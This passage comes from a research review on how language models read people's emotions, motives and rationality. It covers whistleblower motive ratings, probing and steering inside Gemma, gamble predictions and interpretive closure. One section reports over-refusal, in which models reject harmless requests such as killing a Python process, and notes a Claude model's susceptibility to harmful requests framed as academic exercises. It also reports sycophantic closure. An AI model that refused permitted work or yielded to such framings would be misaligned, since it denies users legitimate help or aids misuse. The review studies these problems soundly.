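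Profanity seems to explain part of the problem. In a sentence like "I divorced his ass", the last two words mean "him". Labels from models and outside annotators depended more on such features than AAVE speakers' labels did. The better models also agreed more with outside annotators than with AAVE speakers on joy, anger and disgust. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that readers from the author's own group did slightly better than other readers.

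The writers didn't label their own tweets, and only three AAVE speakers took part. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and the ones in dialect may have covered different topics. Still, this is the strongest evidence here that models misread a group's actual writing. Personas are a poor substitute for tests on real writing. Models asked to play men add anger, but *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* found that classifiers missed more emotion when the writer really was a man.

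### What is known about autistic writers

Autistic people may face a similar problem, but nobody seems to have compared the emotions and intentions that models read into autistic people's writing with what the writers themselves report. Even basic descriptions of how autistic people write are scarce. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that most research on autistic language concerns children and speech.

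Research on human observers gives some reason to expect errors. In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), 81 people watched videos of autistic and non-autistic narrators recalling emotional events, and continuously rated how strongly each narrator felt while speaking. For happiness, the average correlation between the viewers' ratings and the narrator's own was 0.78 for autistic narrators and 0.87 for non-autistic narrators. For sadness, it was 0.86 and 0.91. The correlations for anger and fear did not differ significantly between the groups. Each group had only two narrators, so the gap may reflect those individuals. The viewers could also see the narrators' faces and hear their voices.

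The result fits the *double empathy problem*, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they communicate differently, not because autistic people alone lack a skill. The review *Communication in Autistic Adults* describes growing evidence for it. In text, a likely error is mistaking directness for hostility. *NeuroBridge* (2025), a training program for non-autistic people, includes a scenario in which an autistic person's direct statement comes across as rude. A model trained mostly on non-autistic people's writing might make the same mistake.

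Telling the model that a user is autistic might not help, because its assumptions about autistic people could lead it to misread the user in a different way. In the conversations simulated for *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), the model's behaviour implied that autistic people depend on non-autistic people to take part successfully.

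### Telling a stereotype from a correct inference

Some groups may really feel or express emotions differently, and a model that accounts for this is not necessarily stereotyping. "You're a fool" is often an insult, but Dorn and colleagues note that it often signals banter in African American communities. A model that interprets the phrase the same way whoever says it will misread some people. Giving identical answers for all groups, the standard Herbert and colleagues use for gender, is therefore a useful baseline but not always the right goal.

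A correct inference about a group can also produce systematic errors about its members. Suppose that after a serious argument, 55% of men feel mainly angry and 45% mainly sad, and that the figures for women are the reverse. If a model has learned these figures and must name one emotion, it will be right most often by answering "anger" for every man and "sadness" for every woman. It will be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored gender. But its answers will turn a difference of ten percentage points into one of a hundred, and all its errors will fit the stereotype. Counts of single answers, like those in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, therefore can't show how large a difference the model has learned, but the probabilities it gives each emotion can. In this example, a probability of 0.55 for anger would be accurate for a man, and 0.90 would be an exaggeration.

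The best test would collect accounts of everyday events in which the writers had labeled their own emotions and intentions, then have a model label each account three times, with the writer's social group unstated, stated correctly and stated wrongly. If the model's associations with the group are sound, stating the correct group should make its labels more accurate, and stating a wrong one should make them less accurate. If stating the correct group makes them less accurate, the model is relying on a false or exaggerated stereotype.

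ISEAR is only partly suitable for this because it asked everyone about the same seven emotions, which largely removes from the data any difference in how often men and women feel them. The check on Llama 2 13B shows that the personas led it to make errors about these writers, but not whether men in general are angry more often than women. Self-reports can also mislabel emotions, since a man who has learned that men don't get sad may call his sadness anger. Asking friends as well, as Kahneman suggested for happiness, might reveal this.

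AlDahoul and colleagues tested, without data from real people, whether the models gave Black personas more negative feelings because some headlines would concern Black readers more. If so, the gap should be largest for headlines about race, immigration or policing, but the median odds ratio was 0.61 for those headlines and 0.59 for the other 558. Where a White persona had a 50% chance of a positive rating, an odds ratio of 0.59 would give a Black persona about a 37% chance. The models seem to associate Black people with negative feelings whatever the news is about.

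Dialect needs a different test, because the cue to who the writer is lies in the words themselves. Researchers could ask people who use both AAVE and General American English to describe the same event in each dialect and report what they felt. If a model rated the AAVE version as angrier, neither the event nor the writer's feelings could explain the difference.

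## Do models read people's motives too kindly?

Someone may report a colleague for fraud out of duty, to protect the people the fraud hurts, to get the colleague's job, or to see the colleague suffer. The report can look the same in all four cases. In the two whistleblower studies mentioned earlier, models favoured kinder motives than people did.

Both studies borrow a scenario that Brotzeller and colleagues wrote for German respondents. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Another physician, Dr Bauer, finds out. He either tells nobody or passes the information to the hospital's compliance department, to the authorities or to a national newspaper. Each respondent reads one of these four endings and rates 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). Three statements measure each motive:

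- *Duty*, for example that he wanted to do the right thing.
- *Concern for others*, for example that he wanted to help others.
- *Self-interest*, for example that he wanted to gain an advantage.
- *Intent to harm*, for example that he wanted to humiliate others.

### Similar verdicts, different motives

Wu and Dreher compared two groups of people, of 125 and 742, with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 200 times per ending, playing invented respondents of varying age, gender and student status. The table shows the average ratings of the smaller human group, then those of the five models together, calculated from the study's figures.

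| What Dr Bauer did | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 2.4 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 2.8 | 3.8 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 1.5 |
| Told the compliance department | 5.6 / 5.9 | 3.4 / 5.1 | 2.4 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.2 |
| Told the authorities | 5.0 / 5.9 | 3.5 / 5.0 | 3.0 / 1.8 | 2.5 / 1.3 |
| Told a newspaper | 4.1 / 5.5 | 2.8 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |

Averaged over the four endings, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 points higher, but intent to harm 1.07 points lower and self-interest 0.91 points lower. The gap was widest for the newspaper ending, where people leaned slightly towards agreeing that Dr Bauer wanted to harm someone (3.7, with a midpoint of 3.5), while the models disagreed.

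Careless answers could explain a small part of this. Nobody can rate a motive below 1, so random answers to a statement that everyone else rejects will raise its average. If a tenth of the respondents answered at random and the rest chose 1, the average would be 1.25. But the human data include only people who passed attention and comprehension checks. Carelessness can't explain an average of 3.7. It also can't explain the gap in concern for others, because people rated that near the middle of the scale.

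This disagreement is hard to see in the ratings of Dr Bauer's character. People and models mostly rated him highest when he went to the compliance department or the authorities, and lowest when he stayed silent. Each model's average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller human group at 0.90 or more. But each correlation compares only four averages, so it can be high even when a model misses a distinction that people make. Llama 3.1 8B rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same whether he told nobody or went to a newspaper (4.09 and 4.08), while people gave him 2.70 and 3.38. Its correlation with the human ratings was still 0.92.

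People who saw more intent to harm in Dr Bauer rated his character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, perhaps partly because the models' ratings of intent to harm were so uniformly low that they varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

When Dr Bauer kept quiet about the fraud, however, the models on average credited him with less concern for others than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated his sense of duty at 1.01, almost the lowest possible score, and his self-interest at 4.78. People rated his concern for others about the same whether he reported the fraud or not, perhaps because some thought he kept quiet to spare a colleague. Every model rated it higher when he reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Models may therefore match the motive to the deed, crediting someone who does the right thing with good intentions.

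### Two readings at the same point

A model may give intent to harm a low rating because it hardly represents that motive internally, or it may represent the motive but rate it low anyway, for instance because post-training discouraged it from accusing people who report fraud. Similarly, a high rating for duty may reflect what the model represents, or the model may raise the rating when it answers. To find out, Wu and Shi examined the activity inside Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that anyone can download.

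They preregistered the study in two stages, depositing their hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data to test them. The first registration covered only whether the model hides intent to harm, and the second covered all four motives. Because the researchers had developed the method in a pilot, they tested these hypotheses on 200 newly generated respondents per ending. New respondents are a weaker safeguard here than they would be in a study of people, because a model gives nearly the same ratings whichever invented respondent it plays. The new results matched the pilot to within 0.02.

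The researchers first needed texts whose motives were certain. They wrote 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differ only in the reason for the act. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, Tom believes that people should respect rules, worries about the dog being alone all day, wants the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. Three volunteers judged the motives and agreed with the intended one 98% of the time. The researchers also added versions that mention the hostile motive but deny it, to check that their method did not just respond to hostile words.

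As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to detect whether the model represents a concept. It calculates a score:

s = w·z + b

Here z is the list of standardized activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive. Training sets w and b so that the score tends to be positive for texts with that motive and negative for the others.

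They then ran each survey question about Dr Bauer through the model, stopped just before it answered with a digit, and took two readings. The *internal reading* was the probe's score. The *expressed reading* was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit. If those probabilities are 0.1 for 4, 0.6 for 5 and 0.3 for 6, the expressed reading is 5.2.

Probe scores and ratings have different units, so the researchers converted both to a common scale using the texts with known motives:

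converted reading = (reading − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the motive − average for the opposite motive)

On this scale, texts that state the motive average 1 and texts that state its opposite average 0. The researchers treated intent to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. Suppose texts that state duty average 5.0 on the questions about duty, and texts that state intent to harm average 2.5. If Dr Bauer gets 5.2, his converted reading is (5.2 − 2.5)/(5.0 − 2.5), or 1.08. This would mean the model gives him slightly more credit for duty than it gives, on average, to people explicitly described as acting from duty.

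The registered tests used two endings. The table shows the internal reading followed by the expressed one.

| Motive | Told the compliance department | Told the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 / 1.18 | 0.66 / 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 / −0.15 | −0.15 / −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 / −0.02 | 0.16 / 0.01 |

For duty, the expressed reading exceeded the internal one by about 0.5 in one ending and 0.6 in the other, and for concern for others by about 0.7 in both. For self-interest and intent to harm, both readings were close to zero and did not differ significantly. Wu and Shi conclude that the model expresses more virtue than it represents internally, while the little malice it expresses matches what it represents.

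### How firm the four results are

The finding that the model overattributes duty is well supported, partly because the ratings alone show it. The text didn't say why Dr Bauer reported the fraud, yet the model rated him higher for duty than people in texts that state duty outright. When the researchers added that he had acted from professional duty, the internal reading rose to the level of those texts, and the rating went even further above them. Reporting insurance fraud may be more of a duty than reporting a dog, which would justify a higher rating but would not explain why the internal reading was lower before the motive was stated.

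The probe clearly detects explicit intent to harm, giving readings of 0.90 to 1.01 when the scenario stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. A sentence that only gave him a reason to resent her raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the expressed one by 0.20.

The study rules out the possibility that the model internally reads much more malice in people than it expresses, at least along the direction the probe measures, but the model may still suppress some. The expressed reading was 0.12 to 0.15 below the internal one. That is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the original six-point scale, where the model's entire shortfall compared with people was 0.5 to 1.0 points. The gap between the expressed and internal readings may be due to chance, but both estimates lie at the very edge of their own 95% intervals, which is unusual and makes those intervals harder to trust.

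The results for self-interest and concern for others depend on whether the probes can detect motives that a text only implies. A sentence about Dr Bauer competing with Dr Schmitt for a position raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. A sentence about patients at risk raised the rating for concern by 0.27 and the internal reading by 0.13. The model may have reported motives that it didn't represent. Or the probes, trained on texts that state the motive, may have missed some of what the model inferred. If the probes did miss some, the true gap for concern for others is smaller than the measured 0.7.

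### What the model volunteers

Asking about duty or malice in a survey suggests the idea to the respondent, so Wu and Shi also used a study in which 201 people explained a whistleblower's behaviour in their own words. In the story, Stephan works for an insurance company and learns that his colleagues have misled customers. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending of the story.

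People named an intent to harm, embarrass or take revenge in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the ending. The model did so in 0% to 1% of its completions, or one out of 400 overall. When the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With an equally long sentence about Stephan moving an armchair, it was 0% to 7%. So the model can attribute malice, but rarely does unless the story includes a reason for it. People never saw the version with the grudge, so we can't tell whether 93% is too high.

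The model's ratings gave more weight to virtuous motives than people's did, but its completions don't show the same pattern. When Stephan reported the problem internally or to the regulator, people named duty in 72% to 74% of their answers and the model in only 35%. The model named concern for others more often than people when he reported it internally (87% against 49%), but less often when he went to the regulator (19% against 54%). At least 42% of the completions about the regulator named none of the four motives. Malice was missing in both formats, but the extra duty appeared only when the question mentioned duty.

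### Steering the ratings

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Wu and Shi therefore changed the activations directly, a technique called *steering*, and checked whether the ratings changed too. At the point where the model was about to answer, they added a multiple of the average difference between texts with a motive and texts with its opposite:

h′ = h + α(μ_motive − μ_opposite)

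Here h is the original list of activations, each μ is an average over texts, and α sets the size of the shift. At α = 1, the shift equals the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text. The researchers reversed the direction of the shift for duty and concern for others, which the model had overrated.

The average rating for intent to harm reached the human level at a shift of 0.88, and the average for self-interest reached it at 0.92. Concern for others reached it at only 0.27. The duty rating hardly changed up to a shift of 0.8, where it was still 0.26 points above the human level, but at a shift of 1 it was 0.80 points below.

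So the ratings respond to these directions, but the directions do not isolate single motives. Raising intent to harm also brought self-interest almost to the human level and increased the excess in concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points. No single shift reproduced people's ratings of all four motives. A developer who used this method only to correct low ratings of intent to harm would also make the model rate Dr Bauer's concern for others higher.

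### Newer models, and the people they are compared with

In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the survey to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four models rated his concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points depending on the model and the ending. They rated self-interest lower by 0.10 to 1.46 points and intent to harm lower by 0.08 to 1.71. Their duty ratings were close to people's, except when he went to the newspaper, when they were higher. The pattern is therefore not confined to small or old models, although some of the differences are negligible. It is unknown whether it has the same internal causes as in Gemma, and researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect the Claude models' activations to check.

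These results all come from two similar stories about reporting wrongdoing at work. They don't show how models would interpret a friend who breaks a promise or a sister who stops calling. If models match motives to deeds, they might be less charitable than people in such cases, as they were towards the physician who stayed silent.

Another complication is that the researchers told each model to play a particular member of the German public, using role-play as the persona experiments on gender and nationality did. A model could interpret Dr Bauer just as people do and still answer too kindly if it assumes that respondents are more charitable than they are.

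The human judges might also be too cynical. Dr Bauer is invented, so he has no real motives to check the ratings against, and the models' ratings are too kind only compared with the judges' ratings. The fundamental attribution error may lead the judges to suspect spite in someone who went to the press because nobody else would listen. Neither study can settle whether they do. Real cases would help, especially ones where the whistleblower explained the decision in private messages at the time.

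### Suspicion of harmless requests

Safety training can cause the opposite error, making a model treat harmless users as if they had bad intentions. A programmer who asks "How to kill a python process" wants to stop a program, but the question resembles a request for help with killing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this example to explain *over-refusal*, in which a model rejects harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

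XSTest, introduced in 2023, pairs harmless questions with similar harmful ones to measure how often models refuse the harmless ones. The models of that time are obsolete, but newer audits still use the test. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 21 open models, many of them also no longer current. On XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of harmless prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.44%. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look risky, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. In another test, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish, because its answer might seem discriminatory.

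Across the 21 models, those that refused more harmless requests were no better at refusing harmful ones (the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless requests on OR-Bench and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.80% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

Over-refusal has become rare in some leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them without extra instructions, and 0.34% with the standing instructions it has on the company's website. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.59% and 1.54%. These rates aren't comparable with those on OR-Bench, because Anthropic used its own prompts. There is still some tension between refusing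 harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On cybersecurity coding tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

The figures for Fable 5.1 exclude the separate filters that Anthropic places around the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5, the previous version, refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic made the filters less sensitive for Fable 5.1 but acknowledges that they still block some harmless uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes strong safeguards in both fields for the newest version. These filters are weak evidence about how a model interprets people, because a company can block a type of task to prevent misuse without concluding that the biologist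 asking means harm.

### What a refusal reveals about the model's reading

Even when the model itself refuses, it may not have judged the user to be malicious. Let p be the probability that a user means harm, H the cost of helping such a user, and B the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice if:

pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + H)

If helping a malicious user is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse whenever the chance that the user is malicious is above 1%. It could correctly estimate that a user is 98% likely to be harmless and still refuse. The refusal would reflect how the developer weighted the two mistakes rather than a misreading of the user.

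Many refusals may not involve any such estimate. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models that refuse too often react to superficial signs of risk without reasoning about intent. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) identifies the refusal statements in safety-training data as a significant cause of over-refusal. A model trained on many answers that open with the same stock refusal may learn to produce it whenever a request contains certain words. This is probably only part of the explanation. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods offer little insight into why models reject harmless requests even after training on correct labels.

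### How one model could make both errors

A model could therefore rate a whistleblower too kindly and also refuse an innocent programmer. The tasks differ, because a rating has no consequences in the story while an answer to a user may do harm. But one habit might also contribute to both errors. Gemma mentioned malice in most of its completions when a sentence described a grudge, and almost never otherwise. If models rely too heavily on explicit signs of hostility, they will miss unstated bad motives and infer bad motives from harmless questions that contain the word "kill".

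Such a model would also trust people who describe a harmful request in reassuring terms, and there is some evidence that Fable 5.1 does this. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended. It also seemed somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as calling it an academic exercise. Fable 5.1 is one of the four Claude models that rated Dr Bauer kindly. It refused almost no harmless requests, so most of its excessive suspicion is gone, but it still sometimes reads motives too kindly.

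None of these studies tests the proposed habit directly. Researchers could write requests that vary the user's purpose and the alarming words separately, then have a model answer each one and rate the user's intent to harm on the six-point scale. If the model refused to explain how to kill a Python process but rated the user's intent at 1, the refusal would come from caution or from the wording. A rating of 5 would mean the model had misread the programmer.

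## Do models treat people as more rational and easier to read than they are?

People can act from habit, on a hunch or by mistake, but any rating of Dr Bauer's motives, charitable or not, assumes that he acted for a reason. Similarly, Nadia may have been late because she misread the invitation, in which case it would be a mistake to assume she meant something by it. Gambles are a convenient way to test for this error, because researchers can calculate which option pays best on average and compare it with what people choose.

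### Predicting which gamble people take

Suppose someone can have a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $40. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $40, or $32. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble, but many people prefer the certain $30. People tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and accept it when a gain is unlikely. The pattern reverses for losses. If 70 people in 100 would take the $30, a model that predicts everyone will maximise expected value will be wrong about those 70.

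In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 predict human choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. The models answered both directly and after reasoning step by step, except Claude 3 Opus, which answered only after reasoning. The table shows how well their predictions correlated with the option with the higher expected value and with what people chose.

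| Model | Expected value, direct | Expected value, reasoning | People's choices, direct | People's choices, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at 0.48. When the models reasoned before answering, every model's predictions correlated with it more strongly than that. Their direct answers correlated with it less strongly than people's choices did, so the models overestimated people's rationality only when they reasoned. GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers suggest that it sometimes ignored the probabilities. In the example, it would then treat the gamble as an even chance of $40 or nothing, worth $20, and predict the certain $30, matching most people's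 choice for the wrong reason.

Reasoning also raised each model's correlation with people's choices. It made the models somewhat better predictors, while pushing their remaining errors in one direction.

The figures of 0.94 and 0.48 aren't quite comparable, because a model gave one answer per problem after reasoning, whereas the human figure uses the share of people who chose each option. That difference can't explain the gap, though, because if the human shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the majority always took the better gamble, the correlation would still be 0.87.

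The models gave similar results when Liu and colleagues asked them to choose as if they were participants, or described the participant's background. When GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to the choices people had made. It could evidently predict less rational behaviour but did not do so for people.

"Rational" here has the narrow meaning of maximizing expected payoff. Standard economic theory allows for people who dislike risk, so preferring a certain $30 is not a mistake. The models' predictions left out this ordinary caution as well as actual mistakes.

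### An error that people share

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. They used an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017), in which people looked at 47 choices between sets of sweets. The participants ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. The standard account of such inferences assumes that people usually pick the set they value most:

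P(set j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

Here U_j is the total value of the sweets in set j. Suppose every other sweet is worth 1, and X is worth either 1 or 3. Someone chooses X alone over a set of two other sweets. The formula gives this choice a probability of 0.27 if X is worth 1 and 0.73 if it is worth 3, a ratio of 2.7. If the other set had held only one sweet, the probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.88, a ratio of 1.8. Giving up two sweets is therefore stronger evidence that the person loves X.

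People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of rational models built on this formula. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 after reasoning and 0.65 without it. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation after reasoning was 0.87.

Expected value poorly predicts how people gamble, yet people interpret others' choices as deliberate and consistent. A model that reasons before answering interprets choices in much the same way. If someone grabs the nearest sweets, that reveals little about whether they like them, but both people and models would conclude that they do. Comparing the model's inference with other people's would therefore show near-perfect agreement.

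The ranking task alone doesn't prove that people or models are mistaken, because nobody compared the rankings with what the choosers liked. Liu and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Faro and Rottenstreich, who found in 2006 that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices in their own set of gambles, so models may overestimate rationality either more or less than people do.

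These results are compatible with those of Muchovej and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's inferences did not follow from its own predictions. Liu and colleagues compared predictions and inferences separately with a rational standard, but did not compare them with each other.

### What newer models do

Most of the later evidence concerns the gambles that models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with expected value at 0.86 or more, while those of leading conversational models correlated at less than 0.5. People's choices correlated at 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by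 default. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles worth more than the sure option and 3% of those worth less.

A model that chooses this way could still predict correctly that people don't. But in Liu and colleagues' study, the models' own choices and their predictions of people's choices leaned the same way, so the newer results make it more likely that the error persists.

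Newer models are still irrational in some ways. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium one when the prompt made the purchase sound like a pleasure rather than a practical necessity.

Studies in which models stand in for people give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini avoided risk more than the real participants did, whereas an agent that only maximised expected value would be indifferent to risk. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), GPT-5 simulated users no better with extended reasoning, and GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. The researchers suggest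 that larger models may produce idealised or overly rational responses. That would fit Liu and colleagues' result, but it is only one possible explanation.

Models may also make people look too much alike. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared model predictions with records of how people had played economic games and answered personality surveys. Predictions by the leading general-purpose models varied only 0.53 to 0.70 times as much as people's behaviour. Claude Opus 5 was at the bottom of that range, though its averages were the closest to people's.

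Some of this shrinkage is appropriate. Best guesses about people vary less than the people do, because they leave out whatever the guesser couldn't foresee. For an ideal forecaster, the ratio of the spread of forecasts to the spread of outcomes equals the correlation between them, so a ratio of 0.53 would be correct if the correlation were also 0.53. But treating such predictions as a sample of real people would be misleading, because the unusual people would be missing. People also remain hard to predict. Even when Claude Opus 5 saw all of a person's other survey answers, it got the missing one right only 49% of the time.

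### Guessing what other players will guess

In December 2025, news reports claimed that models overestimate human rationality in strategic games. Their source was HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, which describes models playing "too smart" and losing. The underlying study, *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), supports a weaker conclusion.

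In the game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone else picks at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out too, the best guess is 22, and repeating the same reasoning lowers it to 15 and eventually to 0. People usually stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

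Alekseenko and colleagues described groups of opponents from earlier experiments to five models and asked each model 50 times for its number. The models mostly guessed lower than the people in those experiments had, but a player has to guess below the average to win. When students played with a fraction of one half, their average was 27, so the winning number was about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4's average guess was very close, at 12.7.

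A better measure is the average implied by a model's guess, which is the guess divided by the fraction. The table gives this figure, calculated from the study's results, for the four larger groups whose actual averages are known. A figure below the actual average means the model overestimated how far people would reason.

| Opponents and fraction | Actual average | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
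|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1/2 | 27 | 25 | 41 | 39 | 18 | 4 |
| Students, 2/3 | 37 | 24 | 33 | 33 | 22 | 4 |
| Economics students, 2/3 | 29 | 31 | 39 | 36 | 35 | 24 |
| Conference audience, 2/3 | 19 | 23 | 31 | 32 | 11 | 1 |

Eleven of the 20 figures are too low and nine are too high. Llama 4 Maverick overestimated every group, while GPT-4o underestimated three of the four. The calculation assumes that the models were trying to win, which is not entirely clear because the prompt also described each model as having the same skills and education as its opponents. If the task was to imitate a student, most of the guesses were indeed too low. But the models never played against people, so the experiment can't show that they lose to them.

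*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tests more models. When the fraction was two-thirds, 21 of 28 models guessed lower against other AI models than against people. Across these 21, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median guess was 0 against AI models and 20 against people. A guess of 20 implies an expected average of 30, close to the economics students' average. Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but a model only needs to expect people to calculate less than machines do, which is reasonable.

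Tests against real players' choices don't settle the matter. Huang and colleagues entered models into recorded games of this kind, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17%, about what chance would produce with six players in a game. GPT-5.4 won only 8%, which might mean that it reasoned too far, but win counts don't show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high.

In another game, models seem to have thought too little about their opponents. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), people and models divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the candidate with more trips to a state won it. People took the top ten places in the first mixed tournament, and the models' plans were simpler and more stereotyped. Players submitted one plan in advance and could not adjust it to each opponent, whereas GPT-5 did so well in the study by Sohail and colleagues partly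 because it saw the result of every round.

The evidence from games therefore doesn't support a general claim that models expect too much rationality, though some do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers the possible reason that a model reasons to a fixed depth set by its size. A fixed depth will be too great for some opponents and too small for others.

### Turning an unclear situation into one story

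Players in a game find out who won, but someone who asks a chatbot why a friend has gone quiet may never learn the answer, and the facts they give may fit several explanations. *Interpretive closure* means settling on one explanation or one course of action in such a situation.

For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short prompts about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces and friendships. In one of them, a supervisor has been cold in two meetings and the user asks, "Am I overthinking this?" Half the prompts were written as if by the person involved, and half described somebody else's situation. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered all 24. Yuan and colleagues judged that only 9 of the 72 responses preserved the uncertainty.

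Of the 72 responses, 29 settled on a single account of what had happened. Twenty of these built on the user's suspicion or hope. When a user reported that a date had laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting, Gemini wrote that there was "a strong possibility" that she was interested. The other nine replaced the user's view with a different one. Claude replied to a student who feared that a teacher thought poorly of them that they were "probably reading too much into it".

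Models agreed with the teller in 13 of 36 responses to first-person prompts, compared with 7 of 36 responses to third-person prompts. Reversals were less common with first-person prompts (3, compared with 6). These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the problem is broader than *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the nine reversals support that conclusion.

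### How a hedged answer can still settle the matter

Yuan and colleagues found 63 responses that used words like "maybe" or "it seems" but still favoured one interpretation. Such words make a claim less confident without telling the user what the alternatives are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a user's supervisor is overworked, a 30% chance that she is unhappy with the user's work and a 20% chance that she has heard a rumour. A model answers that she may be overworked and that it would be best to give her some space. The claim that she may be overworked is accurate, but the advice suits only that explanation, and the user has not heard the other two.

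Advice can close a question in the same way. In one prompt, a user wondered whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten or was avoiding the subject. Gemini leaned towards one explanation, then recommended a gentle but direct conversation. Yuan and colleagues count this as closure because the advice treats the problem as awkwardness that talking can fix. But asking the friend is also a sensible way to find out which explanation is true.

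This example shows how strict the researchers' criterion is. A response counted as preserving uncertainty only if it acknowledged the uncertainty, avoided a single interpretation and gave no advice that presupposed one. The researchers found advice that presupposed an interpretation in 63 of the 72 responses. One author did the coding, and the paper reports no measure of agreement with a second coder, so another reader might have classified much of the advice differently.

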